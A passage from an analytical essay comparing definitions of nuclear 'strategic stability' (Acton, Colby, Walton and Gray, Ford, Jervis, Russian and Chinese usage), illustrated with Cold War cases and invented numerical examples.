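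Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, are more cautious about the larger dispute. They say they will not try to decide whether the United States could meaningfully limit the damage from a nuclear war or cannot escape mutual vulnerability. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for more than eighty years, and there have been few crises in which anyone plausibly might have, so there is fortunately too little experience to fill in a table like the one above. Acton noted in 2013 that if two states could credibly renounce pre-emption, neither would need to worry about the other striking first, and crisis stability would cease to be an issue between them. The United States, at least, has not renounced it, and Acton and Panda report that American war plans still include the option of pre-emptive strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces.

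Other writers also define the term narrowly but without Acton's motive clause. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, defines strategic stability in its work on NATO as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive of any kind to launch a nuclear first strike. Christopher Ford, a former National Security Council official, says in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* that nuclear weapons specialists most commonly use the narrowest of Warner's definitions. That would make Acton's version a minority position even among people who want the term to stay narrow.

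Attempts to broaden the term have also continued. New Paradigms Forum's *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability* presents an "updated" definition from a report for the United States Institute of Peace. Under this definition, states that pose an existential threat to each other have strategic stability if their political relations and the military balance leave them with neither a compelling need nor a viable opportunity to use force against each other's vital interests. A planned conventional invasion would therefore count against stability even if neither side feared a nuclear first strike.

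## The definition that keeps nuclear threats for vital interests

Elbridge Colby also defines strategic stability by reference to vital interests, but he treats defending them as the one good reason to use nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the 2013 volume he edited with Gerson, he calls a situation strategically stable if neither side could have a reason to use nuclear weapons except the "vindication of its vital interests in extreme circumstances". Colby, then a research analyst, is now the US under secretary of defense for policy and is leading a review of American nuclear strategy, so his reasoning bears on war plans.

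Colby accepts that first-strike stability is necessary. He wants both sides to have forces that can survive an attack, and neither to start a nuclear war because of a false alarm or fear of losing its missiles. But he thinks two states could meet these conditions and still be in danger, for two reasons.

He begins by imagining that the great powers have removed every incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A government that wanted to invade a neighbour would then have to worry only about conventional forces. The fear of nuclear escalation, which now helps to prevent major wars, would no longer deter it.

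Colby considers his second reason more realistic. A government cannot be certain that its opponent will never use nuclear weapons first, but it might come to believe the opponent never will and send its army across a line that the opponent is willing to defend with nuclear weapons.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between Colby's two cases. Suppose that a government values a province at 10, would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and invades whenever the gain is greater than the expected loss. If an invasion has a 3 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 30 and the government does not invade. In the first case, the chance really falls, say to 0.2 per cent, so the expected loss is 2 and the government invades. In the second case, the chance is still 3 per cent, but the government believes it is 0.2 per cent and invades. The mistaken belief therefore raises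 the risk of nuclear war from zero to 3 per cent, because the government would not have invaded without it.

Colby argues that war becomes more likely whether nuclear weapons have lost their role or only seem to have lost it. The two cases can't both be true of the same situation, but his argument doesn't depend on both being true.

Colby presents the argument as showing that first-strike stability is inadequate, but it seems to work better against the more ambitious aim of removing every incentive for first use. Even when two states both have secure nuclear forces, one may still have reason to fire a small nuclear weapon at an invading army. Colby says that a threatened state could "sensibly use nuclear weapons" under first-strike stability. Acton's definition does not count such use as instability either, so Acton could accept both of Colby's reasons and reply that they concern deterrence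 rather than stability.

### The stability–instability paradox

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that stability at the nuclear level makes conflict at lower levels more likely. Writers usually credit it to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who published it in 1965. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither can start an all-out nuclear war without ruining itself, so a threat to start one over a limited invasion is hard to believe. The side with the stronger army can then expect a war to stay conventional and has less reason to avoid it.

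The last step is the weakest, because a government can rely on the chance that a conventional war will escalate out of control, without threatening deliberate suicide. In the example above, any chance over 1 per cent is enough to prevent the invasion. The strength of the paradox therefore depends on how likely accidental or panicky escalation seems. Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1980s, wrote that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence", but he doubted that arms control could ever bring the danger of unintended escalation close to zero. Colby's second reason describes an attacker who wrongly believes in the paradox.

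### West Germany and the American guarantee

The paradox is most awkward for a state that practises extended deterrence, the threat to use force, including nuclear weapons, to defend allies. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that deterring a Soviet attack on the United States itself was not very demanding. Deterring an attack on Western Europe was harder, because it lay close to the Soviet Union and faced larger conventional forces. Wohlstetter said in 1985 that the purpose of the American strategic force had been "to deter or fight a war in Europe".

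NATO needed West German soldiers and industry to defend Western Europe. Because the fighting would start in West Germany, its leaders wanted assurance that the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons against a superior conventional attack, and that it would use them on the territory of the Soviet Union's allies rather than on German soil. According to Gavin, this led to an American strategy of striking early and aiming at the enemy's forces. That strategy undermines first-strike stability because it gives the other side reason to fear losing its weapons.

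Fully accepting mutual vulnerability would have eased that fear but weakened the American guarantee to West Germany. A West German chancellor would have had to ask whether an American president would risk New York for Hamburg. If the answer was no, West Germany's obvious alternative was to build its own bomb, which Gavin thinks could have led to war with the Soviet Union. The United States therefore promised to protect West Germany, partly to keep it from building nuclear weapons, and never fully accepted mutual vulnerability. Even after the arms control agreements of 1972, it spent heavily on accurate missiles, such as the MX and the Trident D-5, that could attack Soviet forces.

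Gavin concludes that strategic stability, in the sense of mutual vulnerability, was incompatible with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That may be too strong. Soviet missiles could devastate American cities throughout the 1970s and 1980s, whatever weapons the United States bought, yet West Germany did not build a bomb. Its leaders were unhappy about this, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned in the late 1970s that too perfect a stability between the superpowers could weaken the protection of their allies. But they lived with a good deal of American vulnerability, which leaves room for a middle position.

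### Limited strikes between states that can destroy each other

Colby thinks the United States can't escape mutual vulnerability with Russia and China, and that trying to would be dangerous. He proposes to protect allies by threatening limited nuclear strikes. A state that was losing something vital would fire a few nuclear weapons to show that it was willing to run further risks, while leaving its opponent a dignified way to stop.

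The strike should look restrained because its purpose is bargaining. Colby suggests using low-yield weapons against targets connected with the aggression, such as the bases it was launched from. He would avoid cities, national command centres and the enemy's long-range nuclear forces.

Both sides also need survivable forces, and Colby wants America's rivals to feel confident in theirs. He wants Russia and China to have limited options too, because a state that can only choose between doing nothing and launching a massive attack might choose the attack out of frustration. He would still give the United States better options than its rivals. He doesn't mind if the two sides have unequal numbers of weapons, as long as each can retaliate devastatingly and has enough limited options.

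Communication matters more under Colby's definition than under one concerned only with preventing a first strike, because leaders would have to control their forces after nuclear explosions and talk to the enemy during a war. A limited strike fails if the other side mistakes it for the start of a large one.

Colby's position on missile defence depends on the opponent. Against Russia and China he would defend military bases in the war zone, and perhaps command posts and retaliatory forces, but would not attempt a complete national shield. Either country could overwhelm one more cheaply than the United States could build it, and might adopt a more dangerous posture to be sure its missiles would get through. Against Iran and North Korea he would allow any defence that works, because he does not want the United States to accept vulnerability to them at all.

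In 2013 Colby thought American forces lacked a suitable weapon. Trident missiles were accurate and could get through air defences, but their warheads had yields of around 100 kilotons or more. Bombers could carry smaller weapons but might not reach their targets. He proposed putting four of the low-yield W76 warheads that he and Acton debated on each of two missiles per submarine. The United States now has a low-yield Trident warhead, the W76-2, which Liang (2026) lists in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* among the weapons available for limited use.

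Schelling had recommended something similar to President Kennedy in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. In a memo that Gavin discusses, Schelling advised choosing nuclear targets for the message their destruction would send to Soviet leaders. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze later objected that such an exchange was "a mug's game" with no natural end. If the United States used three weapons, he argued, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States then twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage of a full first strike.

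Colby has an answer to part of this. Nitze's sequence ends in a first strike because he assumed striking first would bring an advantage. If neither side can disarm the other, that last step gains nothing, and leaders have time to stop and think. Schelling wrote in 1962 that limited nuclear reprisals become much less dangerous when nobody gains by acting quickly. This is a good reason to include first-strike stability in the definition, but it doesn't settle which side gives way at three weapons, or six. Colby admits that nobody could be confident of controlling the exchange, and says this uncertainty is why the threat works. So he deliberately preserves some risk of escalation to deter conventional war.

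### Two rivals in the same crisis

Colby concedes that nobody can neatly define "vital interests" or "extreme circumstances", and some of the vagueness is deliberate. He prefers "extreme circumstances" to "last resort" because an opponent might take "last resort" to mean that it can safely keep escalating until every other option has run out. He likes "vindicate" because it can mean either to avenge an interest or to defend it. These are different policies, since a state can avenge the loss of a territory long after it could have saved it.

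Vagueness is a problem in a definition that analysts have to apply, even if it may help a government making a threat. In 1961 the United States believed that abandoning West Berlin could destroy West German faith in NATO. According to Gavin, the Soviet Union was arguably acting to stop West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons. Each government could sincerely have claimed a vital interest. If both had been prepared to use nuclear weapons only on those grounds, each could have called the situation stable under Colby's definition, which would be absurd for Berlin in 1961.

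Colby adds that the interests must be "established, well-understood, and reasonably conceived". If the important condition is that they are reasonable, someone has to decide whose position on Berlin was reasonable before deciding whether the situation was stable. In the 2013 debate on Colby and Gerson's volume, he wanted to preserve legitimate incentives for nuclear use and weaken illegitimate ones, but rivals in a crisis are unlikely to agree on which incentives are legitimate.

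The definition is more useful if the important condition is that interests are well understood. Each state then only needs to know in advance what the other would fight for, and doesn't have to accept the other's claims. By this test the border between the two German states was fairly stable, because everyone knew what an invasion would mean. The test works less well where claims overlap. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, while an American government might decide that the island's defence was vital to the balance of power in Asia. Each could understand the other's position perfectly and still have a reason to use nuclear weapons in the same war.

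American officials don't always apply the same standard to both sides. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw called the shorter-range nuclear forces of US adversaries "the most destabilizing nuclear weapons" at a conference in Omaha in August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group. Yet by Colby's 2013 reasoning, small, accurate Russian or Chinese weapons could be stabilising, since they give Moscow and Beijing an alternative to a massive strike.

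### The case for being able to disarm an opponent

Some strategists think limited options are not enough. Lieber and Press wanted the United States to be able to disarm a weaker adversary whose leader might use a nuclear weapon to escape conventional defeat. If the leader fires one as a warning, his threat depends on the weapons he has left. If the United States can destroy those, he gains much less by firing the first.

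Lieber and Press accepted a greater risk that an adversary would launch nuclear weapons out of fear. Acton argues that this trades stability for deterrence, and that people should describe it as a trade-off.

Colby avoids the choice by applying his definition only to states that could devastate the United States even after an American attempt to disarm them, which in 2013 meant Russia and China. He therefore rejects a disarming strategy against those two but has no objection in principle to one against North Korea. He defends the restriction by arguing that only great powers can do truly cataclysmic damage.

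But the restriction is hard to justify from the definition's wording. A dictator whose regime is about to fall is surely in extreme circumstances, and he will regard his survival as a vital interest. Colby denies the dictator the allowance he gives Moscow and Beijing, on the grounds that the dictator's arsenal is too small, and this gives the dictator a reason to build a larger one.

### Colby's view in office

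Colby has kept the main elements of his position. In March 2026 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first Trump administration's nuclear declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. That 2018 policy limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances to defend the vital interests" of the United States, its allies and partners, which is very close to his 2013 wording. In Omaha in August he confirmed that the policy would not change.

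He also still rejects seeking dominance over China. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, he said in Omaha, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang notes that this comes close to recognising mutual vulnerability with China, which the United States has traditionally refused to do. According to an NBC News report described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants his review to emphasise damage limitation less, without necessarily abandoning it. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment expects the United States to keep some ability to limit damage from either Russia or China. He thinks the administration has postponed the harder question of whether it could limit damage from both at once.

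Supporters of a larger arsenal object that limited threats depend on superiority. An enemy will hesitate to answer a small American strike, they argue, only if it knows that it would lose a larger exchange. This argument extends the case for a disarming capability to use against the great powers as well. The Arms Control Association replies that this theory of escalation is no better tested than the alternatives.

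Colby's view of which side would be more resolved has changed more. In 2013 he argued that limited nuclear use could make sense, especially for a defender who cared more about the outcome than the attacker, though he recognised that the balance of resolve might favour America's adversary. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech to the National War College in May, Colby (2026) said that the balance could favour the adversary in many plausible wars. The United States would be fighting far from home for interests that are important but "not existential", while its opponent might see his political survival at stake. Because contests in bearing pain tend to favour the side that cares more, Colby gave priority to stopping an invader from seizing and holding an ally's key territory, so that the opponent must choose between accepting failure and escalating. Selective punishment comes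 later, if political leaders want to force an end to the war.

That makes Colby's case for limited nuclear strikes harder to defend, because in 2013 he described nuclear deterrence as bargaining by inflicting pain. An opponent who cares more about Taiwan than the United States does should be willing to answer each strike with another. But Colby has not given up on such strikes. Liang reports that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear attacks on Chinese troops and defence industry. In Omaha he asked for more "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional wars. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, said that more such weapons would make an adversary less likely to use its own. Neither man clearly said whether the United States might use them first.

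Colby's policy towards NATO raises the West German problem again. He wants Europeans to take over most of their own conventional defence while the United States continues to provide nuclear protection. Critics in a *Foreign Policy* analysis, which the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 summarises in *NATO 3.0, un pariu periculos*, argue that conventional defence and nuclear protection are hard to separate. They say a president might hesitate to order a nuclear strike to defend Poland, but would calculate differently if American soldiers were under attack there. Colby himself argued in 2013 that nuclear threats deter through the risk that a war gets out of control. His argument supports the critics, because withdrawing American troops reduces that risk.

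## The holistic definition: stability as a condition of political relations

Whether an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend Poland depends on political commitments as much as on the weapons. The strategy scholars C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray take a similar view of strategic stability in general. In their chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, they call the usual approach "weapons-oriented" because it focuses on how changes in military power affect the chance of war. They propose a "holistic" conception, in which stability is a condition of the whole international system and weapons are one factor among many, alongside ideology, geography, economic change, religion, alliances and the character of individual leaders.

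Walton and Gray think American officials were right to take great care over nuclear planning during the Cold War, since a badly designed strategy could have put hundreds of millions of lives at risk. But they object to treating the arsenals as the source of the danger. Nuclear weapons, they write, no more caused the Cold War than tanks and aircraft carriers caused the Second World War. The superpowers distrusted each other for ideological, historical and geopolitical reasons, and armed themselves because of that distrust.

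Gray had argued in 1980 that nobody can discuss stability without already holding a view about how deterrence works. If the United States deployed a missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, an analyst who thought Soviet leaders mainly feared attack would call it destabilising, while one who thought they respected only superior strength would call it stabilising. Gray himself took a side in this dispute. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes him as writing in the same article that the United States could not accept a crisis stability that ruled out its own first use of strategic nuclear weapons. His point about hidden assumptions is still a good one, but Acton's definition partly escapes it, because whether a missile makes Soviet leaders fear for their forces is a question of fact, even if a hard one.

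### The same arsenals in 1988 and 1989

In 1988 very few observers expected an upheaval in Eastern Europe. By the autumn of 1989 its communist governments were collapsing, and nobody could safely predict whether the Soviet Union would use force to save them. Walton and Gray point out that the US-Soviet nuclear balance had not changed significantly in that time. An index of stability based on warheads and silos would therefore have been much the same in both years, despite the largest political change in Europe since 1945.

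They credit the peaceful outcome mostly to Mikhail Gorbachev's personality and values, the caution of the first Bush administration, and luck. They complain that experts had spent two decades arguing over details such as how much weight the Soviet SS-19 missile could carry, while few had considered how to keep the Soviet Union from lashing out if its empire began to fall apart.

The history of arms control supports them too. The superpowers agreed on deep cuts only in the early 1990s, when their leaders already thought a nuclear war between them very unlikely. Peace made arms control possible, whereas negotiators had hoped that limits on weapons would build trust and so make war less likely. Walton and Gray add that the 1920s were the golden age of arms control, but the Depression still created the conditions for militarism and war.

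Podvig (2012), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, offers a similar account of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the limits only after experience led them to conclude that the defences would not provide useful protection, whereas Schelling credited McNamara's persuasion. Podvig calls this a triumph of politics over theory. His account only modestly supports the holistic view, because a government can give up an ineffective weapon without becoming friendlier.

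Comparing 1988 with 1989 can show that politics matters, but it can't show that forces are irrelevant, because the forces stayed the same while the politics changed. A defender of the narrow definition could even argue that 1989 supports it, because Soviet forces could survive an attack and Gorbachev could therefore watch his alliance collapse without fearing that Washington would use the opportunity to disarm him. Testing that claim would require a similar upheaval between states with vulnerable forces.

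Walton and Gray also use "unstable" to mean both likely to change and likely to lead to war. The political order of Eastern Europe was about to change in 1989, but that does not establish that a war between the superpowers was more likely than in 1988. They accept that instability can allow change for the better, so they know that political change does not always make war more likely. A hostile stand-off can remain very dangerous for decades, and an empire can dissolve with little violence. Their evidence is strongest on how quickly political arrangements can change, but a definition of strategic stability has to concern the risk of war.

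### How the Berlin crisis ended

The forces also changed during the period Gavin's history covers. In 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over West Berlin, the United States had a large nuclear advantage. It still had one in 1963, when the two governments reached an implicit bargain that the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. The result, which the historian Marc Trachtenberg calls a "constructed peace", came about without mutual vulnerability.

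By the time of the 1972 arms control agreements, the two sides were mutually vulnerable. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin argues that détente, the easing of tension that people often credit to those agreements, began to fray soon afterwards. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. The SS-20 was mobile and hard to destroy, qualities that American negotiators had described as stabilising, yet it helped to bring on the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. Gavin claims only that strategic stability did not produce good relations, not that it caused the breakdown.

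His cases can be set beside the end of the Cold War:

| | Relations in crisis | Relations settled or improving |
|---|---|---|
| Large American nuclear advantage | Berlin, 1961 | Bargain over Germany, 1963 |
| Each side able to devastate the other | Missiles in Europe, early 1980s | US-Soviet cooperation, 1990 |

Good and bad relations occurred under both kinds of nuclear balance, which is evidence that political relations do not simply follow from the weapons. It is better evidence than the comparison of 1988 with 1989, but there are only four cases, and much else changed between 1961 and 1990.

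The narrow definition instead makes a claim about the left-hand column, implying that a crisis is more dangerous when one side's forces are vulnerable. Gavin's own account of 1961 tends to support this. He writes that if Kennedy had considered using nuclear weapons at all, he would have had strong incentives to use them massively and pre-emptively, to limit the damage from any Soviet reply. The 1963 bargain ended the quarrel over Berlin, but the imbalance in forces had made the quarrel more dangerous while it lasted.

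Gavin concludes that the solution to Berlin had nothing to do with strategic stability. He seems to be right if strategic stability means mutual vulnerability. But the bargain centered on whether West Germany would have nuclear weapons. West Germans could accept going without them only because of the American guarantee, which Gavin thinks required a nuclear advantage. So the case shows that a political settlement had to come first, and that this one still depended on what forces the United States had.

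### Trade and the hope of a permanent peace

After the Cold War, some critics went further and concluded that the old concept had become obsolete. According to the Hoover Institution, George W. Bush's administration came to office arguing that the threats of the new century were fundamentally different from those of the past. Thomas Scheber argued in 2008 that the Cold War idea no longer suited the times. Frank Harvey's 2003 argument about trade supported the same conclusion, since first strikes matter little if economic ties have made a large war between the United States and Russia unlikely.

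Later events have weakened this argument. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although it sold much of its gas to the European countries that opposed it. The United States and Russia have not gone to war with each other, so Harvey's prediction has not failed outright. But the danger of such a war is no longer remote, and trade did little to prevent the events that revived it. A defender of Harvey could reply that the United States itself never traded much with Russia, but in that case their ties were also too weak to have made war remote in 2003.

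The same events support Walton and Gray's argument. The New START treaty set the same limits on American and Russian long-range forces before and after the annexation of Crimea, yet relations between the two countries deteriorated badly. This is the reverse of the comparison between 1988 and 1989. Harvey was right to look at politics but wrong to expect political relations to stay good.

American officials had meanwhile built a policy on similar hopes. Ellen Tauscher, then the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in a speech in Berlin that the United States wanted a concept of "Mutually Assured Stability" to replace thinking associated with mutual assured destruction (Tauscher 2011, *European Contributions to Nuclear Disarmament and Conflict Resolution*). In a later speech, the State Department described the idea as a world of increasingly interdependent states with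 incentives to cooperate on political, military and economic issues.

Tauscher asked the International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former defence secretary William Perry, how to get there. In *Mutual Assured Stability* (2012), the board observed that its instructions conflated two goals, a world without adversarial relations and a world with very few nuclear weapons. It concentrated on the second because the first might not be achievable in an acceptable time.

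The board defined mutual assured stability as a relationship with these features:

- Nuclear weapons are no longer central to either side's security, and neither needs to deter the other by threatening nuclear destruction.
- Nuclear war is a remote possibility because the two sides have no major quarrels over ideology, territory or natural resources.
- The benefits of economic, political and diplomatic integration offset any advantage that a state might see in nuclear conflict.

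It then listed six components that the United States and Russia would need: a shared sense of responsibility for nuclear weapons, secure storage of nuclear materials, the ability to see what the other side was doing, the ability to respond to surprises, economic cooperation, and cooperation on public health. It suggested first steps ranging from sharing early-warning data to working together on tuberculosis and the promotion of healthy lifestyles.

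This is hard to dispute, but the definition explains very little. Two states with no serious quarrel over ideology, territory or resources will rarely fight, whatever weapons they own, so calling them stable only repeats that they have little to fight about. The definition also gives no guidance while such quarrels exist, which is when governments need it. The board's most useful proposals for that period were sharing data on missile launches and giving five years' notice of new nuclear systems. An advocate of the narrow definition could have made both proposals, because they reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

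The board doubted that the United States could reach such a relationship with Russia. Three of its members said that the conditions for it were unlikely ever to arise, and that they were unnecessary for the large cuts in nuclear weapons that the three favoured. This is a serious practical objection to a broad definition, because a government that makes friendship a requirement for stability may put off agreements that hostile states could reach now. Even Walton and Gray, who wanted a broad definition, described mutual assured stability as little more than a vague concept.

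In June 2013, Tauscher and former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov argued in *MAD About You* (2013) that the time was ideal for moving to mutually assured stability, because relations had improved since the Cold War. Russia annexed Crimea nine months later. In 2015, a keynote speaker at a U.S. Strategic Command event complained that Russia and China had given nuclear weapons a larger role since 2009, when Obama had asked them to do the opposite.

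### Ford's wider reading

Christopher Ford also considers first-strike incentives too narrow a subject, but he has no faith in interdependence. In a 2013 chapter, he compared strategic stability to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can do better by changing only his own strategy. For Ford, the great powers have strategic stability if none of them can expect to improve its position by using armed force directly against another. His definition covers attacks with tanks as well as missiles.

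Suppose a government values the present situation at 10. Invading a rival's ally would be worth 15 if the rival gave way and 2 if it resisted. If the government expects resistance, it does better not to invade, and the situation is stable in Ford's sense. If it expects the rival to give way, the situation is unstable, even if neither side could gain anything from a nuclear first strike.

Ford's definition is much easier to apply than Walton and Gray's because it still concerns incentives. It does not require good faith, friendship or respect for law, and Ford says that calculating those incentives should restrain even a ruthless aggressor. He also denies that stability is always good. Stability protects the existing distribution of power, so a state that wants to change that distribution has reason to undermine it. Few defenders of the narrow definition would say this of first-strike stability,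 which in principle benefits both sides.

In a speech that New Paradigms Forum published in December 2024, Ford used the war in Ukraine to defend his wider reading. He argued that Vladimir Putin had turned mutual vulnerability into an "offensive nuclear umbrella". Because any direct clash with Russia might become a nuclear war, Putin could threaten escalation to discourage the West from helping Ukraine. Ford suspected that China was preparing to do the same over Taiwan. He granted that such a situation might be stable in the first-strike sense, but said it did not feel stable in any ordinary sense.

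This is a recent example of the stability–instability paradox, and it shows that the narrow definition of stability can be met during a major war in Europe. The example fits Ford's definition less well than he suggests. He defines stability by the incentives of great powers to attack each other or each other's allies. Ukraine is not a great power, and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. Read literally, the definition implies that the United States and Russia could have had strategic stability throughout the invasion. Ford could extend it to attacks on any country that a rival cares about, but he would then have to say how much the rival must care. Colby has the same problem with vital interests.

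Ford's remedy also differs sharply from that of Tauscher's advisers. He thinks Western governments spent three decades trying to draw other states into a peaceful order through trade and institutions, and neglected military strength. He wants more nuclear and other forces and a greater willingness to accept risk, whereas the advisers wanted more trade, transparency and scientific cooperation. Both start from a broad definition of stability, so a government that adopts one could still choose either missiles or trade agreements, depending on what it thinks causes wars.

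### A scale that nobody can read

Walton and Gray offer no test as definite as Ford's. They describe a scale from extremely stable to extremely unstable, but admit that anyone can make only "an educated guess" about where the world stands on it. They illustrate the difficulty with the years before the First World War, whose causes historians still dispute. The European balance of military power changed little between the Moroccan crisis of 1911, which diplomats settled, and the crisis of July 1914. Even with a century of hindsight, Walton and Gray cannot say when the system became critically unstable.

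Their longest example is Europe in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Spain began to receive great wealth from the Americas around the time printing presses were spreading Martin Luther's ideas across Germany. The money helped the Habsburg rulers fight for dominance, and the religious split gave people more reasons to fight. More than a century of warfare followed. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 became possible only after religious passions had cooled and Spain had lost some of its advantage over its rivals. The number of cannon on each side would explain little of this. But the account depends on knowing the outcome, and someone living in 1520 could not have known that the printing press and Spain's new income would matter more than many other changes.

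Assuming that a relationship is stable can even be dangerous. Walton and Gray note that a leader who believes this may feel free to make empty threats for an audience at home. These threats usually have no consequences, but occasionally the other side reacts, and the belief in stability helps to cause a war.

Even if nobody can measure the condition, the concept can help analysts decide what to study. Someone who took it seriously in the mid-1980s might have spent less time on the payload of missiles and more on what the Soviet Union would do if Poland or East Germany broke away. In 2013 Walton and Gray used it to argue that the American preoccupation with the Islamic world was short-sighted. They urged Washington to concentrate on relations among the great powers and to discourage an alliance between China and Russia. That advice has held up much better than the optimism about Russia in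 those years, although an analyst could have given it without mentioning stability.

The concept is far less useful for choosing between policies. Suppose a proposed missile defence would reassure allies, alarm Russia, cost a great deal and please voters. Walton and Gray's approach requires an analyst to consider all these effects but provides no way to weigh them against each other. In *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, Legvold makes a related complaint about experts who broaden the term to mean reducing the risk of nuclear war. He observes that the term then applies to every nuclear-armed state but leaves open which steps or agreements would reduce the risk. The narrow definition covers less, but an analyst using it could try to answer whether the missile defence would make Russia fear more for its ability to retaliate.

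### What arms controllers had assumed about politics

Acton replied to earlier critics that nobody had claimed weapons alone cause wars, and his reply applies to Walton and Gray as well. Jervis gave much the same answer in 1991, and noted that arms controllers never worried about British forces being vulnerable to an American attack.

Jervis still thought that the arms controllers' focus on vulnerable weapons was too mechanical, and that they had assumed the political context when they should have examined it. As a result, they may have exaggerated the danger of crisis instability and expected too much from technical agreements. He found it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it began. He concluded that aggression and long spirals of hostility had been stronger causes of war.

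He also found a gap in the standard calculation, in which a leader does better to strike once he puts the probability of attack above F ÷ W, the cost of striking first divided by the cost of absorbing a first strike. Jervis objected that leaders also care how they will fare if peace lasts. Let L be the loss that a leader expects from continued peace, with a negative figure if he expects to gain. If p is the probability of attack, waiting then costs p × W + (1 − p) × L on average. Provided that L is smaller than F, striking looks better once p exceeds:

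(F − L) ÷ (W − L)

The figures below are invented. W is 100 in both cases, and F is 50 if the enemy's forces are vulnerable to a first strike and 97 if they can survive one.

| Expected loss if peace lasts (L) | Threshold, enemy forces vulnerable | Threshold, enemy forces survivable |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (peace is valuable) | 67% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 40 (peace is costly) | 17% | 95% |
| 90 (peace is nearly ruinous) | Strikes in any case | 70% |

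Walton and Gray could fairly point to the column for vulnerable forces. A contented government would wait until it thought an attack 67 per cent likely, while a discontented one facing the same weapons would strike at 17 per cent. An analyst who knew only F and W would miss this difference. Political relations therefore affect both the chance that a crisis begins and how a government behaves during one.

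The other column supports the narrow side. If neither state can gain much by striking first, the same political change lowers the threshold only from 98 per cent to 95. Survivable forces make the decision much less sensitive to relations between the two governments, which is valuable if Walton and Gray are right that those relations can turn bad without warning. The exception is a government that expects peace to be almost as bad as nuclear war. It might strike at 70 per cent, and no arrangement of nuclear forces would fully remove the danger. Its main reason for attacking would be despair about the future rather than fear of a first strike, so Acton would not count most of that danger as strategic instability.

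## Russian and Chinese definitions: conventional forces, missile defence and parity

Walton and Gray broadened the definition of strategic stability to better explain war. Russian and Chinese officials have also broadened it, but they are parties to the disputes it covers. They can refuse to discuss nuclear cuts until Washington discusses whatever else they include in the definition.

In January 2011, while the Russian parliament was considering the New START treaty, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov argued that talks on further cuts would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including missile defence, non-nuclear strategic weapons, weapons in space and imbalances in conventional forces. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, the Russia specialist Matthew Rojansky writes that Lavrov and a few other prominent Russians use the term even more broadly, as shorthand for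 security in general. In this usage, NATO's expansion, provocations by former Soviet neighbours and disputes over energy routes all count as "destabilizing". Acton calls this usage "diplomatic spackling paste", after the filler used to repair cracks in walls.

### Threats to the arsenal and threats to everything else

Acton's definition covers only the items on Lavrov's list that could reduce the number of Russian warheads reaching their targets after an attack, such as missile defences and accurate long-range weapons. NATO's advantage in tanks and aircraft could make Russia lose a conventional war, but it would leave most of the nuclear force intact. Western influence in Ukraine or Georgia has even less to do with whether Russian missiles survive.

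Missile defence and precision weapons are most dangerous when used together against a state with few missiles. In the hypothetical figures below, an attacker destroys part of a state's missile force on the ground, then intercepts four in five of the missiles the state launches in response.

| | Missiles that get through, from a force of 50 | From a force of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack destroys 90%, no defence | 5 | 50 |
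| Attack destroys 90%, with defence | 1 | 10 |
| Attack with added precision weapons destroys 96%, with defence | 0.4 | 4 |

These figures are averages. In the last row, if each interception is independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that nothing from the small force gets through, and about a 1 per cent chance for the large one. China therefore had more reason than Russia to fear a given defence, because its arsenal was for decades far smaller. Russian officials worried about what the United States might build later. Lavrov told the UN General Assembly that American assurances about missile defence were not enough, and he asked for "solid legal guarantees".

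Conventional forces are harder to classify under the narrow or broad definition, because a missile that can destroy an airfield may also be able to destroy a mobile nuclear launcher. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine reflects both a fear of losing a conventional war and a concern about the nuclear balance. In it, the government reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened the existence of the state. It also listed strategic missile defence and non-nuclear precision weapons among the dangers facing the country, partly because they upset the balance of nuclear forces. A US offer to limit precision weapons would partly address both concerns.

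Russian specialists also attach more importance to parity than the narrow definition seems to require. Rojansky attributes this partly to history. He writes that after repeated invasions, Russians tend to believe that major wars happen and that a state must be able to survive them, and that they readily accept that leaders start wars irrationally. Generalisations about a whole nation are hard to test, but these would explain the preference for parity. A planner who expects an irrational enemy won't rely only on a calculation that a first strike would leave the attacker worse off, and will want a margin of strength as well.

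### Russian disagreements about what the arsenal is for

Most Russian specialists still nominally accept the definition in the 1990 joint statement with the United States, according to Rojansky. In practice, the specialists he calls traditional want rough parity between the two sides' military potential and strict limits on attempts to change it. They give less attention than Americans do to the incentives in a particular crisis.

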